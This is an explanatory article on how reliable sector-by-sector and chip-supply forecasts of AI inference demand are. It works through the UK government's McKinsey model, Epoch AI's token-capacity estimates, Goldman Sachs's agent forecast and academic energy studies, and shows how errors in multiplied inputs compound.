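# How reliable are sector-by-sector forecasts of AI inference demand?

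## What is being forecast, and the two ways to forecast it

Forecasts of AI inference demand are estimates of how much computing capacity people, companies and governments will need to run AI models. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, such as replying in a chat, summarizing a contract or writing code. Training, which builds the model, is a separate activity that also needs chips. Utilities use inference forecasts when planning power plants and lines, AI companies when ordering hardware, and governments when writing rules or offering subsidies. Forecasters mostly use one of two methods. A sector model estimates demand in each industry or user group and adds up the results. A supply-share estimate starts from the stock of AI chips and assigns part of it to inference.

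The basic unit of inference is the token, often a word or part of one. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), put it at three to four characters of English. A model reads a request as input tokens and writes its answer as output tokens, and the two cost different amounts to process. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that chips process all the input tokens in parallel, then write the output one token at a time, rereading the model from memory for each one.

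Compute means computing capacity. Engineers measure it in operations per second, purchasers in chips, and planners increasingly in gigawatts (billions of watts). A chip count mixes old and new hardware of very different speeds, while a site's power supply changes slowly and limits what its owner can install. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that over the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for processors more than of the processors themselves. By July 2026 Microsoft (2026) was reporting its expansion in gigawatts, with another gigawatt added in a single quarter.

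Some gigawatt figures refer to IT load, the power that the computing equipment draws, and others to the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of site power to IT load is called power usage effectiveness. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, assume that it mostly lies between 1.05 and 1.40 for commercial data centres. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates, calculates that if a billion people each use 24 watt-hours of AI a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor.

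### Demand, use and capacity

A forecast may refer to demand, use or capacity. Demand is the amount of inference buyers would run at a given price. The word has no fixed meaning without a price, since people would run far more at a tenth of the cost. Use is the amount they actually run. Capacity is the amount the installed chips could serve.

Use cannot exceed demand or capacity, so in the simplest case it equals whichever is smaller. Usage records therefore show demand when chips are plentiful, but only capacity when chips are short. In a shortage, they omit unmet demand, which is what buyers would pay for at current prices but cannot get. Shops and hotels have had the same problem for decades. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), a study of inventory control, notes that a shop that sells four units knows demand was four if it still has stock, but only that demand was at least four if it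 has run out. Statisticians call such records censored. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) applies the same limit to lodging, where bookings at a full property don't include the guests who found no room. According to *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), sales understate demand whenever stock runs out, so a forecaster who uses them in a model needs a statistical correction.

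AI usage data have probably been censored in this way. Hood told investors in October 2025 that she had expected Microsoft's capacity to catch up with demand and that it had not. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) quotes her as saying "We still have demand that exceeds supply". *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes paying customers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, running into usage limits and outages. A cloud company has a commercial interest in describing its product as oversubscribed, so Microsoft's sales are better evidence than Hood's statements. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that it sold extra capacity in the same quarter it freed that capacity up, as one would expect if the shortage were real. The size of the shortage is unknown. When an analyst asked Hood in 2025 how much revenue it had cost Microsoft, she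 could not give an exact number.

This matters when scoring a forecast. Suppose a country's chips can serve 4 trillion tokens a day and serve exactly that. A forecaster who predicted demand of 3 trillion was wrong by at least 1 trillion. A forecaster who predicted 6 trillion may have been right, too high or even too low, and we can't tell which from usage records. Calling 6 trillion an overestimate would confuse a forecast of what people want with a forecast of what companies build. Price rises and rationing can help in estimating unmet demand, but both need careful interpretation. If sellers raise prices until buyers want no more than the chips can serve, use equals demand again, but at the new price rather than the one the forecaster assumed.

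Usage can also overstate demand. Companies now insert AI summaries into search results whether or not anyone requested one, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that the resulting tokens reflect product strategy rather than willingness to pay. Capacity contracts are not a measure of demand either. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for compute through May 2033, however much it uses. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The commitment reflects Anthropic's own expectation of future demand, so using it as observed demand in a forecast would be circular.

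### The two formulas

A sector model works from people to chips. For each sector the forecaster multiplies the number of users by the share who adopt AI, the tasks each adopter sets per day, the tokens per task and the compute per token, then divides by utilisation, and finally adds the sectors together:

**Chips needed = sum over sectors of (U × a × n × k × c ÷ η)**

Here U is users, a adoption, n tasks per adopter per day, k tokens per task, c the chip-days needed per token at full output, and η (eta) utilisation, the fraction of a chip's potential output that is used. The formula divides by η because requests fall at night and operators keep spare machines, so a provider needs more chips than the average load implies. Published models use different inputs. Garland and Heneghan multiply a university's headcount by the share of people active each week, their weekly messages and the weeks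 of use in a year. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) starts from the population of an area and takes about 14.4 requests per user per day from public ChatGPT statistics.

A supply-share estimate runs from chips to tokens:

**Tokens served per day = N × φ × r × η**

N is the stock of chips, φ (phi) is the inference share (the fraction of AI compute used to serve models rather than for training or research), and r is the number of tokens a chip can process per day at full output. Some estimates go only as far as electricity use. For example, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) multiplies chips by power draw, utilisation and operating hours, separately for training and inference, then adds the site's overheads.

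Since r is 1 divided by c, the two formulas express the same relationship in opposite directions, and they would agree if the inputs were perfect and there were no unmet demand. But errors affect them differently. The sector model divides by utilisation, while the supply-share estimate multiplies by it, so setting utilisation too high makes the first underestimate the chips needed and the second overestimate the tokens that existing chips produce.

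A hypothetical country with two sectors shows how the results can differ. Suppose one chip at full output processes 1 billion tokens a day and utilisation is 50%.

| | Software | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 20 million |
| Adoption | 50% | 25% |
| Tasks per adopter per day | 20 | 20 |
| Tokens per task | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per day | 5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Chips needed at 50% utilisation | 10,000 | 2,000 |

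The sector model estimates demand at 6 trillion tokens a day, which would take 12,000 chips to serve. If the country owns 20,000 chips and analysts believe 40% of them serve inference, those 8,000 chips can serve 4 trillion tokens a day at 50% utilisation. At least three explanations could fully account for the gap of 2 trillion. Both figures may be right, in which case a third of demand is going unmet. Adoption among software workers may be 30% instead of 50%, which would cut demand to 4 trillion. Or the inference share may be 60%, which would raise supply to 6 trillion. Unmet demand would be a reason to build more capacity, but lower adoption would not, and a higher inference share would mean that the chips the country seems to lack are already running. A forecaster who lowers the adoption figure until the totals match removes the disagreement without finding out which input caused it.

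The product form also groups very different jobs under the word "task". Bahi puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours and a job delegated to a coding agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) at 150 watt-hours, though the second figure rests on a single source. An average over both kinds of task depends heavily on the share of each.

### Error, bias and spread

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. Signed errors keep their plus or minus, so overestimates and underestimates cancel in a sum. Absolute errors drop the sign, so they don't cancel. Suppose the invented country later builds enough chips for use to equal demand, and software uses 4 trillion tokens and offices use 2 trillion. The signed errors are +1 and −1 trillion, so the forecast total of 6 trillion is correct. The absolute errors add up to 2 trillion, a third of everything the country uses.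 This may not matter to a grid operator whose data centres serve both sectors, but an official who relied on the forecast to reserve computing capacity for software firms will have reserved too much.

Bias is the average signed error over many forecasts, and spread is the scatter of the errors around that average. With spread measured as a standard deviation, the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the spread. A forecaster with a small spread can still be badly wrong if the bias is large. Epoch AI's first, purely theoretical model of chip performance overestimated the results of real test runs by a factor of five on average. Its researchers then removed most of the bias by adjusting three parameters to fit 111 runs. They could do this because they had measured results to fit, which don't yet exist for demand in 2030.

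AI forecasts tend to miss by multiples, and percentages measure such misses unevenly. A forecast of double the outcome is 100% too high, but a forecast of half the outcome is only 50% too low. The natural logarithm of forecast divided by outcome treats them evenly, at +0.69 and −0.69. Garland and Heneghan use a similar log ratio to compare their model's chip speeds with 13 published measurements not used to tune it, and find a typical miss of 0.46, or a factor of about 1.6. When they simulate a university's electricity use, they draw one such factor and apply it to every type of request, reasoning that a mistake about chip speed affects them all. Because this error is shared, it does not shrink as sectors are added. In the table above, if chips turned out half as fast as assumed, both sectors would need twice as many.

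Bias can also come from the common, reasonable-looking shortcut of estimating an institution's AI electricity use by multiplying a "typical" energy figure by the number of prompts its staff type. In Garland and Heneghan's model, this estimate is about 3.4 times too low at present-day use, because a minority of heavy requests consume most of the energy and because one visible prompt can trigger several hidden calls to the AI model. The 3.4 figure is simulated, not measured, but both effects lower the estimate at every institution that takes the shortcut, so adding institutions together would not cancel the error.

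### Tokens, gigawatts and dollars

A forecast can be right in one unit and wrong in another, because the conversion factors between units also change. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025 (cited in Bahi). Someone who forecast Google's electricity use correctly but divided it by the 2024 energy per prompt would have predicted far too few prompts. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that 326 terawatt-hours, a high projection of US electricity use for AI in 2028, would yield about 650 quadrillion tokens a year, deliberately holding efficiency at its 2024 level. If energy per token fell to a tenth of that level, the same electricity would yield ten times as many tokens.

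Longer requests have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of one recent generation of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens per second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000, as long coding sessions can. A forecaster who predicted output tokens correctly but missed a shift towards such sessions could be wrong by a factor of up to 40 about the hardware needed.

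Forecasting in dollars adds another conversion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* compares a blended price of about $1 per million tokens on a marketplace for many models with $25–30 for leading proprietary ones, so the use of cheap tokens can grow rapidly while revenue barely changes. Litowitz and colleagues note that competition can also lower prices without saving any electricity. Cheaper tokens then attract new uses. In the invented country, a forecaster might correctly predict 6 trillion tokens a day. But if chips had meanwhile doubled in speed and prices had halved, the country would need 6,000 chips instead of 12,000, and the companies serving it would earn half the revenue they had planned for.

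## How sector models of AI demand work and what drives their results

Forecasters rarely have every input a sector model needs, so they substitute more easily estimated ones, such as company spending or the number of people with smartphones. Each substitute adds assumptions, and a single input often accounts for most of the difference between a high forecast and a low one. The consultancy McKinsey's model for the UK government is a useful example because its method is public, though many of its inputs are not.

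### The UK government's model

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the model to project the country's compute demand and supply over ten years. DSIT (2025) describes the method in Annex B of the evidence published with the government's Compute Roadmap, and gives the results in gigawatts of IT load. McKinsey estimated AI demand from businesses, consumers, the public sector and model training, then added demand for ordinary computing such as databases and web services.

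For business use, they began with the work that AI could automate in each industry and the value this would create. They used industry adoption rates and the computing needs of typical uses to turn that potential into company spending on generative AI. Dividing the spending by the operating cost of a watt of data-centre capacity gave gigawatts. In simplified form:

**Gigawatts for business use = sum over industries of (V × a × s) ÷ m**

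Here V is the value AI could create in an industry, in billions of pounds per year; a is the share of that potential that firms have adopted; s is the share of the value they spend on running AI; and m is the cost of operating one watt, in pounds per year.

Annex B contains no values for these inputs. The only costs per watt that DSIT published are £9.5 in London and £8.4 in northern Virginia, from a comparison of places to train a model. Suppose AI could create £100 billion of value a year in a hypothetical industry, firms have adopted a quarter of it, and they spend 20% of the resulting value on running AI. Their £5 billion would pay for about 0.5 GW at the London cost, or 1 GW at half that cost. One watt drawn all year uses 8.8 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about £2.60 even at 30 pence each, so the £9.5 must cover much more than electricity. How much of the price of chips and buildings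 to include is an accounting choice, and the forecast is inversely proportional to the resulting cost per watt.

Adoption is just as hard to measure, because estimates depend on the survey question. DSIT reports that 21% of UK businesses were using AI in July 2025, and also cites a global McKinsey survey in which 71% of companies used generative AI in at least one function.

For consumers, the analysts forecast how many times a day a connected person would use a large language model, then multiplied by the compute needed per interaction, which they projected from past trends. DSIT expects compute per token to grow by a factor of up to 1.3 a year as requests get longer and models more complex. At the top rate, the requirement would be 4.8 times higher in 2030 than in 2024. But DSIT also reports that the energy used per ChatGPT prompt has fallen to a tenth of its 2023 level. Forecast compute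 per interaction therefore rises several-fold by 2030 or falls sharply, depending on which trend the forecaster extends.

The business and consumer calculations also react differently to cheaper computing. If the cost of producing a token halves, consumers need half as much compute as long as the forecaster keeps the number of interactions fixed. Business demand stays at the same number of gigawatts if the forecaster keeps company spending fixed, because firms then run twice as many tokens. This amounts to a price elasticity of demand for tokens of zero for consumers and minus one for businesses. Annex B does not justify the difference. DSIT acknowledges that a leap in efficiency could shrink the compute shortage or, by encouraging adoption, enlarge it.

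McKinsey published more of the inputs to an earlier, global model that also divides demand between business and consumer use. *Generative AI*, an article on demand for chips, sorts business uses into six types, such as writing software and answering customers. It assumes that firms will pay up to about 20% of the value a use creates, and leaves out of the forecast any use that costs more than this to run. This rule excludes one of the six types, summarising large or unstructured material such as medical scans. The other five reach 90% adoption in 18 years in the base case, and in 13 or 28 years in the alternative cases.

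A cut-off like this can go out of date quickly. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) estimates that the cost of producing a token falls 60–70% a year. At 65% a year, a use that cost eight times what firms would pay for it would meet the cut-off two years later, and the forecast would jump.

For consumers, McKinsey assumes ten basic interactions a day per smartphone user in 2030. The conservative case has half as many interactions as the base case, and the accelerated case has one and a half times as many. Consumers account for about 70% of generative-AI compute in the base case, so halving their interactions removes 35% of the total. Slower business adoption in the conservative case also cuts the share of potential value that firms capture by 2030 from about 25% to 15%. If compute falls in proportion, that removes another 12% of the total, and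 the fall in consumer interactions explains about three-quarters of the drop from the base case to the conservative one.

None of the three cases, as McKinsey describes them, varies the compute per interaction. But by Bahi's estimates, a job delegated to a coding agent uses more than 400 times as much energy as a short chat answer. If one chat in a hundred became a delegated job, average energy per interaction would rise more than fivefold, far outside the 50% to 150% range. The UK model may use different values, but it multiplies the same two quantities.

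Some of the UK forecast doesn't come from sectors. To estimate demand for AI computing other than generative AI, the analysts took global forecasts of demand for AI servers, informed by Nvidia's expected chip shipments, and subtracted the part explained by generative AI. If they underestimated generative AI, the remainder could therefore be too large, leaving the total about right but the breakdown wrong. For training, they took the known costs of developers such as OpenAI, projected past growth forward and divided by operating cost per watt. If they used the same cost per watt throughout, an error in it would affect the estimates of business, public-sector and training demand together.

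### The 2035 range

The analysts modelled business use by industry all the way to 2035. They modelled the other parts only to 2030 and extended them in line with global trends. The totals for 2035, in gigawatts, are:

| Scenario for 2035 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, private sector | 4.8 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| AI, public sector | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary computing | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
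| Total | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |

Ordinary computing is the same in every scenario, so the whole range comes from AI, and almost all of it from private AI use.

In the medium scenario, demand grows by about 21% a year from 2025 to 2030, from 2.4 to 6.3 GW, then by about 9% a year to 2035. If it kept growing at the earlier rate, it would reach 16.5 GW in 2035, well above the high scenario. The 2035 figure depends heavily on how sharply growth slows after 2030. The analysts based growth in those years on global trends for everything except business use.

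DSIT projects that inference will rise from 16% of total UK compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. Its separate figure of up to 62% covers only generative-AI inference. If the 57% belongs to the low scenario and the 71% to the high one, inference would need 4.2 or 9.7 GW, roughly 85% of all AI demand in either case. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* gives a lower global share of 60% in 2030, with 93.3 GW for inference and 62.2 GW for training. A higher British share is plausible because developers can train models wherever power is cheap, while some services need a data centre near their users or inside the country.

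### The 2030 compute gap

The UK model's best-known result is that the country could be short of up to 5 GW of compute by 2030. DSIT puts 2030 supply at 3.3 GW and demand at between 5.1 and 8.5 GW, so the 5 GW shortfall assumes the highest demand. Annex B describes medium demand of 6.3 GW and "base" supply of 3.3 GW as the expected outcome, which leaves a gap of 3 GW.

But the chart of the medium supply scenario shows a total of 5.3 GW in 2030, made up of 3.2 GW of AI capacity and 2.1 GW of other capacity. A misprint is unlikely, since the chart's values for 2025 and 2035 add up to 1.8 and 8.5 GW, the same totals given elsewhere. The 3.3 GW looks more like the low supply scenario. If supply grew at a constant rate from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 3.3 GW in 2030 and continued at that rate, it would reach about 5.5 GW in 2035, close to the low scenario's 5.4 GW. Boswall, in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*,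 a blog post on electricity bills, also treats 3.3 GW as the bottom of a range, with 6.3 GW at the top.

With those three supply figures, the gap in 2030 for each pairing, in gigawatts, is:

| Demand | Supply 3.3 | Supply 5.3 | Supply 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 5.1 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Medium, 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| High, 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

A negative number means spare capacity. The last column is the least certain because it depends on Boswall's reading. Pairing medium demand with medium supply gives a gap of 1 GW, a third of the expected gap in Annex B and a fifth of the headline. The same correction shrinks the gap for AI alone, which the annex puts at 2.7 GW. If ordinary computing grows by 6% a year to reach its 2.4 GW in 2035, as the annex projects, it will need about 1.8 GW in 2030. That leaves 4.5 GW of demand for AI, 1.3 GW more than the chart's AI capacity. DSIT's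 *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) lists the corrections officials made in April 2026, which changed the environmental estimates but not the supply figures.

The gap between demand and supply is also sensitive to small changes in either. Raising medium demand by 10% would widen the 1 GW gap by more than 60%. Supply is uncertain too, because it includes data centres that nobody has announced. The analysts estimated these from the UK's share of investment by the largest cloud companies. They expect that share to fall from 9% to 5% by 2030. If it stayed at 9%, this part of supply would be 80% larger.

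The gap also does not measure unmet demand. Demand and supply both start at 1.8 GW in 2024, which effectively assumes that British data centres met all demand for British compute that year. Much of the work could also run abroad. DSIT accepts that AI workloads can technically run anywhere in the world, and says that current data centres already cover the needs that must stay in the country. If a data centre in Norway answers a British office worker's request, that request still adds to the gap even though the demand has been met.

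### Extrapolating from software engineers

In May 2026, Epoch AI made a much simpler estimate for one group of heavy users, software engineers. It multiplied the roughly 30 million software engineers worldwide by 47%, the share of developers who used AI daily in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, to get 14.1 million people. It then assumed that all of them used AI as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple, at 1 million to 25 million output tokens each a day. That gives about 14 trillion to 350 trillion output tokens a day, or roughly 0.2 to 4 billion a second.

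All of that spread comes from tokens per engineer. The other inputs are uncertain as well, but much less so:

| Input | Value used | Possible range | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 30 million | 20–50 million | 2.5× |
| Share using AI daily | 47% | 47–100% | 2.1× |
| Output tokens per user per day | 1–25 million | 1–25 million | 25× |

Epoch AI produced the range for engineers but left it out of its headline figures. Including it would widen those figures to between 0.1 and 6.8 billion tokens a second.

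The figure of 1 million output tokens a day is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. That is about 24 million tokens a day for each employee, input and output combined. Epoch AI converted this to about 1 million output tokens by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, a typical ratio for coding agents. The estimate would be 2.6 million with 8 input tokens per output token and 0.2 million with 128. Meta's employees include people who don't write software, so its engineers probably use more than the average.

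The higher figures come from reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens along with the input they require. With Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model, it buys 25 million. A factor of five in the range therefore reflects the choice of model, not how much engineers want to use AI.

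Average spending can also be lower than a spending limit. If 14.1 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, the bill would exceed $1 trillion a year, or $75,000 per engineer, which is more than many of them earn. Meta's rate of use would cost about $15,000 a year per engineer at the Opus price and $3,000 at the Kimi price. Those sums are more plausible for ordinary companies, so the bottom of the range deserves more weight than the top. Epoch AI itself calls the estimates highly uncertain. Token records from a few hundred ordinary software firms would narrow them much more than a better count of the world's programmers.

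### Agents and labour-equivalents

To forecast token use, Goldman Sachs simulated AI agents doing common tasks, such as booking travel or handling a customer service call, and counted the tokens each task used. It forecasts that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month, with consumer use growing 12-fold. It expects 12% of knowledge workers to use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040, so its high total depends on heavy use by a minority.

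Nearly all of the growth depends on the simulated tasks. Goldman Sachs also expects people to send language models 11 billion queries a day by 2030, but even at 5,000 tokens each, those would account for less than 2% of the 120 quadrillion tokens. The analysts attribute the rest to agents that repeat many queries in sequence, using 10, 20 or 50 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Assuming a multiple of 10 instead of 50 would change the answer fivefold, and simulating different jobs might change it as much. In one case they examined, a voice agent that must respond in real time cost more than the human it would replace.

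The starting point is uncertain too. A 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month implies that the world used 5 quadrillion a month in 2026. In the same month that Goldman Sachs published its forecast, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. From that base, reaching 120 quadrillion would take only nine-fold growth. Two forecasters could therefore agree about 2030 and still report very different growth rates if they used different estimates of current use.

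The engineer estimate conflicts even more with Goldman Sachs's total. Epoch AI's range for engineers is 11 to 275 quadrillion tokens a month, counting both input and output. The upper end is more than twice Goldman Sachs's forecast for the whole world in 2030, and even the lower end is double its implied world total for 2026. The two figures can't both be right as demand forecasts, but part of the difference is that Epoch AI estimated how much engineers would use if they all used AI as Meta's staff do, while Goldman Sachs forecast actual use.

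In a labour-equivalent model, the forecaster assumes that AI does the work of a certain number of people and multiplies their total working days by the tokens needed for a day's work. This method doesn't use adoption rates. For illustration, if AI did the work of 1 billion people for 250 days a year, at 10 million tokens per person per day, it would use 2.5 quintillion tokens a year, or about 210 quadrillion a month.

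The forecaster can then estimate electricity use from prices. If a million tokens sell for $1, a day's work costs $10. If 60% of that price covers the cost of delivering the tokens, and a tenth of that cost is electricity, then 60 cents goes to electricity, which buys 10 kilowatt-hours at 6 cents each. The total is 2,500 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 8% of the world's current electricity use.

The weakest input is again tokens per day of work. If a day's work takes 1 million tokens, the total falls to 250 terawatt-hours, and if it takes 100 million, the total rises to 25,000, most of the world's present electricity consumption. Meta's 24 million tokens per employee lies between those values, but nobody knows how much of the employees' work those tokens did. Electricity estimates based on token prices will also be too low if companies sell tokens below cost. The method is best for estimating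 how much electricity a given level of automation would need, but it can't predict how much automation to expect.

### Academic models by industry

Economists have produced models with far more industries, though mostly to answer a different question. In *Watts and Bots*, Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2024) began with expert scores of how much AI could help with each of 19,265 work tasks. They averaged the scores for each occupation, then averaged the occupations, weighted by wages, to get a score for each of 55 US industries. Following Daron Acemoglu's earlier work, they assumed that firms would profitably hand over 23% of the exposed tasks to AI and save 27% of the labour cost on each, an average saving of 6.2% across all exposed tasks. In their model, output rises in proportion to productivity, and energy use rises in proportion to output.

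The total is 28 petajoules a year, or about 7.8 terawatt-hours, equal to 0.03% of US energy use. This is the extra energy the wider economy uses when it produces more, such as for heating extra buildings, not the power used by chips. Education accounts for 12.5 of the 28 petajoules. Publishing is about the same size and has two-thirds of education's productivity gain, but its energy use rises by only 0.003 petajoules because education uses over a thousand times as much energy per dollar of output in the data. The ranking of industries depends far more on the conversion from dollars to energy than on the estimates of AI exposure.

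Harding and Moreno-Cruz describe their figure of 7.8 terawatt-hours as closely aligned with an estimate that the AI servers Nvidia was expected to deliver in 2023 would use 5.7 to 8.9 terawatt-hours if they ran at full capacity. The match isn't evidence that their figure is accurate, because it concerns the economy's extra output, while the other estimate covers the electricity used by servers. The two cost-saving assumptions matter more, since doubling both would quadruple the total.

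Georgia Tech's *AI Increases Productivity, And That Comes With Energy Costs* (2025), which summarizes the journal version, adds that the researchers hold industries near their present size and leave out new tasks that AI might create. Those omissions are especially serious for a forecast of inference demand, because coding agents that run for hours are doing some tasks that nobody used to do.

A more recent paper, *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026), maps the AI exposure of occupations onto surveys of US energy use. It uses two methods, one that scales each sector's energy use by the exposure of its workforce and another that weights occupations by their relevance to energy use. Like Harding and Moreno-Cruz, it covers the energy that AI-assisted work affects, not the compute that serves it. According to its introduction, earlier assessments either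 described the effects of adoption qualitatively or combined them with compute without a breakdown by sector.

Garland and Heneghan model AI inference at Australian universities. They estimate that a university with 20,000 students uses 17 megawatt-hours of electricity a year through AI, rising to 287 in a 2030 scenario with much heavier use. The top 10% of requests account for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying the number of prompts by a typical energy figure would understate the 2030 total by a factor of about 15. The result depends far more on the mix of tasks that students and staff give to AI than on how many of them there are, but the mix is harder to find out.

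### How uncertainty multiplies

Every model described so far multiplies uncertain inputs, and the product is more uncertain than any of them. Suppose a forecaster has five inputs and a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two on each. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The forecaster then has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2^√5, or 4.7, of the true total. If every input is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 2^5, or 32.

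Actual forecasts usually fall between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in each pair of inputs, then:

**Combined factor = 2^√(5 + 20ρ)**

A correlation of 0.3 gives a factor of about 10. Some correlation is likely, because a single cause can affect several inputs. If AI turns out more useful than the forecaster expected, more people will adopt it, each adopter will give it more tasks, and the tasks will get longer. Other errors offset each other. Late adopters may use AI less than early ones, so a forecaster who underestimates adoption may overestimate use per adopter.

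The errors are also lopsided in gigawatts, because a forecast that is five times too low misses by more than one that is five times too high. In the independent case, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average outcome is 3.3 times the median. Multiplying the median value of each input gives the median outcome, so a utility that needs the average load across possible futures would plan for too little if it used that figure.

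The same arithmetic shows that better data on tokens per engineer would reduce the forecast's uncertainty most. If the three ranges in the table on software engineers are equally likely to contain the true values and the errors are independent, tokens per engineer accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance in the logarithm of the result. Even with exact values for the other two inputs, the forecast would be nearly as uncertain.

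DSIT's UK scenarios for AI demand in 2035 look narrow. They run from 5.0 to 11.2 GW around a medium figure of 7.2 GW, or about a factor of 1.5 in each direction. To get a range that tight by multiplying five independent inputs, a forecaster would need to know each input to within about 20%. DSIT does not attach a probability to the range, and notes that the projections largely depend on existing trends continuing. Garland and Heneghan drew their inputs at random from wide distributions thousands of times and got a far wider spread for a single university. Their 95th percentile for present-day use is 47.1 megawatt-hours, 15 times the 5th percentile of 3.1. In their 2030 scenario, the ratio is 20.

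## Estimates from chip supply and the share used for inference

Estimates based on chip supply don't rely on the weakest input of sector models, the number of tokens each user needs. Analysts can work out the stock of AI chips fairly closely from company accounts, but they have much less evidence on how much of that stock serves users.

### From chips to tokens

In May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how many tokens AI chips can produce, showing every step. It counted Nvidia's two newest chips, the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million of one and 1.5 million of the other by the end of 2025, and together they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that every chip sat in a rack of 72, every rack ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

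A rack answering a request does two kinds of work: it calculates, and it moves data between memory and processors. The model treats the two as simultaneous, so a job takes as long as the slower one. Reading the prompt is mostly calculation. With 8,000 tokens of input, it takes a GB200 rack about 1 millisecond per user. Writing the answer is mostly data movement, because the rack rereads the model's 500 gigabytes for every step. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the rereading takes 868 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred. Operators therefore process many requests together in a batch. While the rack waits for data on one batch, it can start reading the prompts of the next. For a batch of B users, the time in milliseconds is:

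**Time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B**

The two expressions are equal at about 869 users. In smaller batches, extra users add little time because they share the rereading. In larger ones, calculation determines the batch time, and extra users only slow everyone down. At 869 users, a batch takes 1.3 seconds and produces 869,000 tokens, or about 670,000 a second. Longer prompts need far more calculation, so with 25,000 tokens of input the two expressions are equal at only 130 users. After further refinements, the theoretical output was about 610,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack and 36 billion for all the chips.

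Real racks fall short of this. Epoch AI corrected its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design. The runs came from a public collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and lose 5 milliseconds on every token. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. The largest test systems were much smaller than a full rack, so the final figures extrapolate beyond the data.

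The table below gives the results for answers of 1,000 tokens. The last column adds the input tokens that the chips would read in the same second.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

The figure in the bottom row is probably too low for coding agents. The researchers treated each request as new, but most of the input in a long session is earlier conversation, and a provider can store the results of reading it. When they converted engineers' spending into tokens elsewhere in the same article, they assumed that 80% of input was stored this way. If the chips had to read only the other 20%, capacity for long sessions could be several times higher. SemiAnalysis explains that memory limits this gain,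 because long conversations fill a chip's fast memory and operators have to move stored results to slower devices.

The number of tokens a given supply of chips can produce also depends on the model. Epoch AI guesses from Kimi K2.6's price that it is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so running only the largest models would produce fewer tokens from the same chips.

### Capacity compared with tokens served

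Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and Exponential View's estimate for all providers works out at about 5 billion. Epoch AI concluded that Google's chips could serve all 5 billion with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least at the two shorter prompt lengths. Epoch AI appears to have compared total traffic with capacity for output tokens alone. If the 5 billion includes input tokens, as Google's figure very likely does, it should be compared with the last column of the table. The world's traffic would then use about 3% of capacity at the shorter lengths and 8% at the longest.

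Three things may explain why AI companies say they are short of chips despite that much spare capacity. Some chips are used for training or research, leading models may be much larger than Kimi K2.6, and chips serving customers produce far less than they could. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress called AI 2027, assumed that OpenAI got 10% of the theoretical output from its inference chips in 2024 because it is hard to group requests into batches. If the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, utilisation adds a factor of five to the uncertainty, more than the inference share does.

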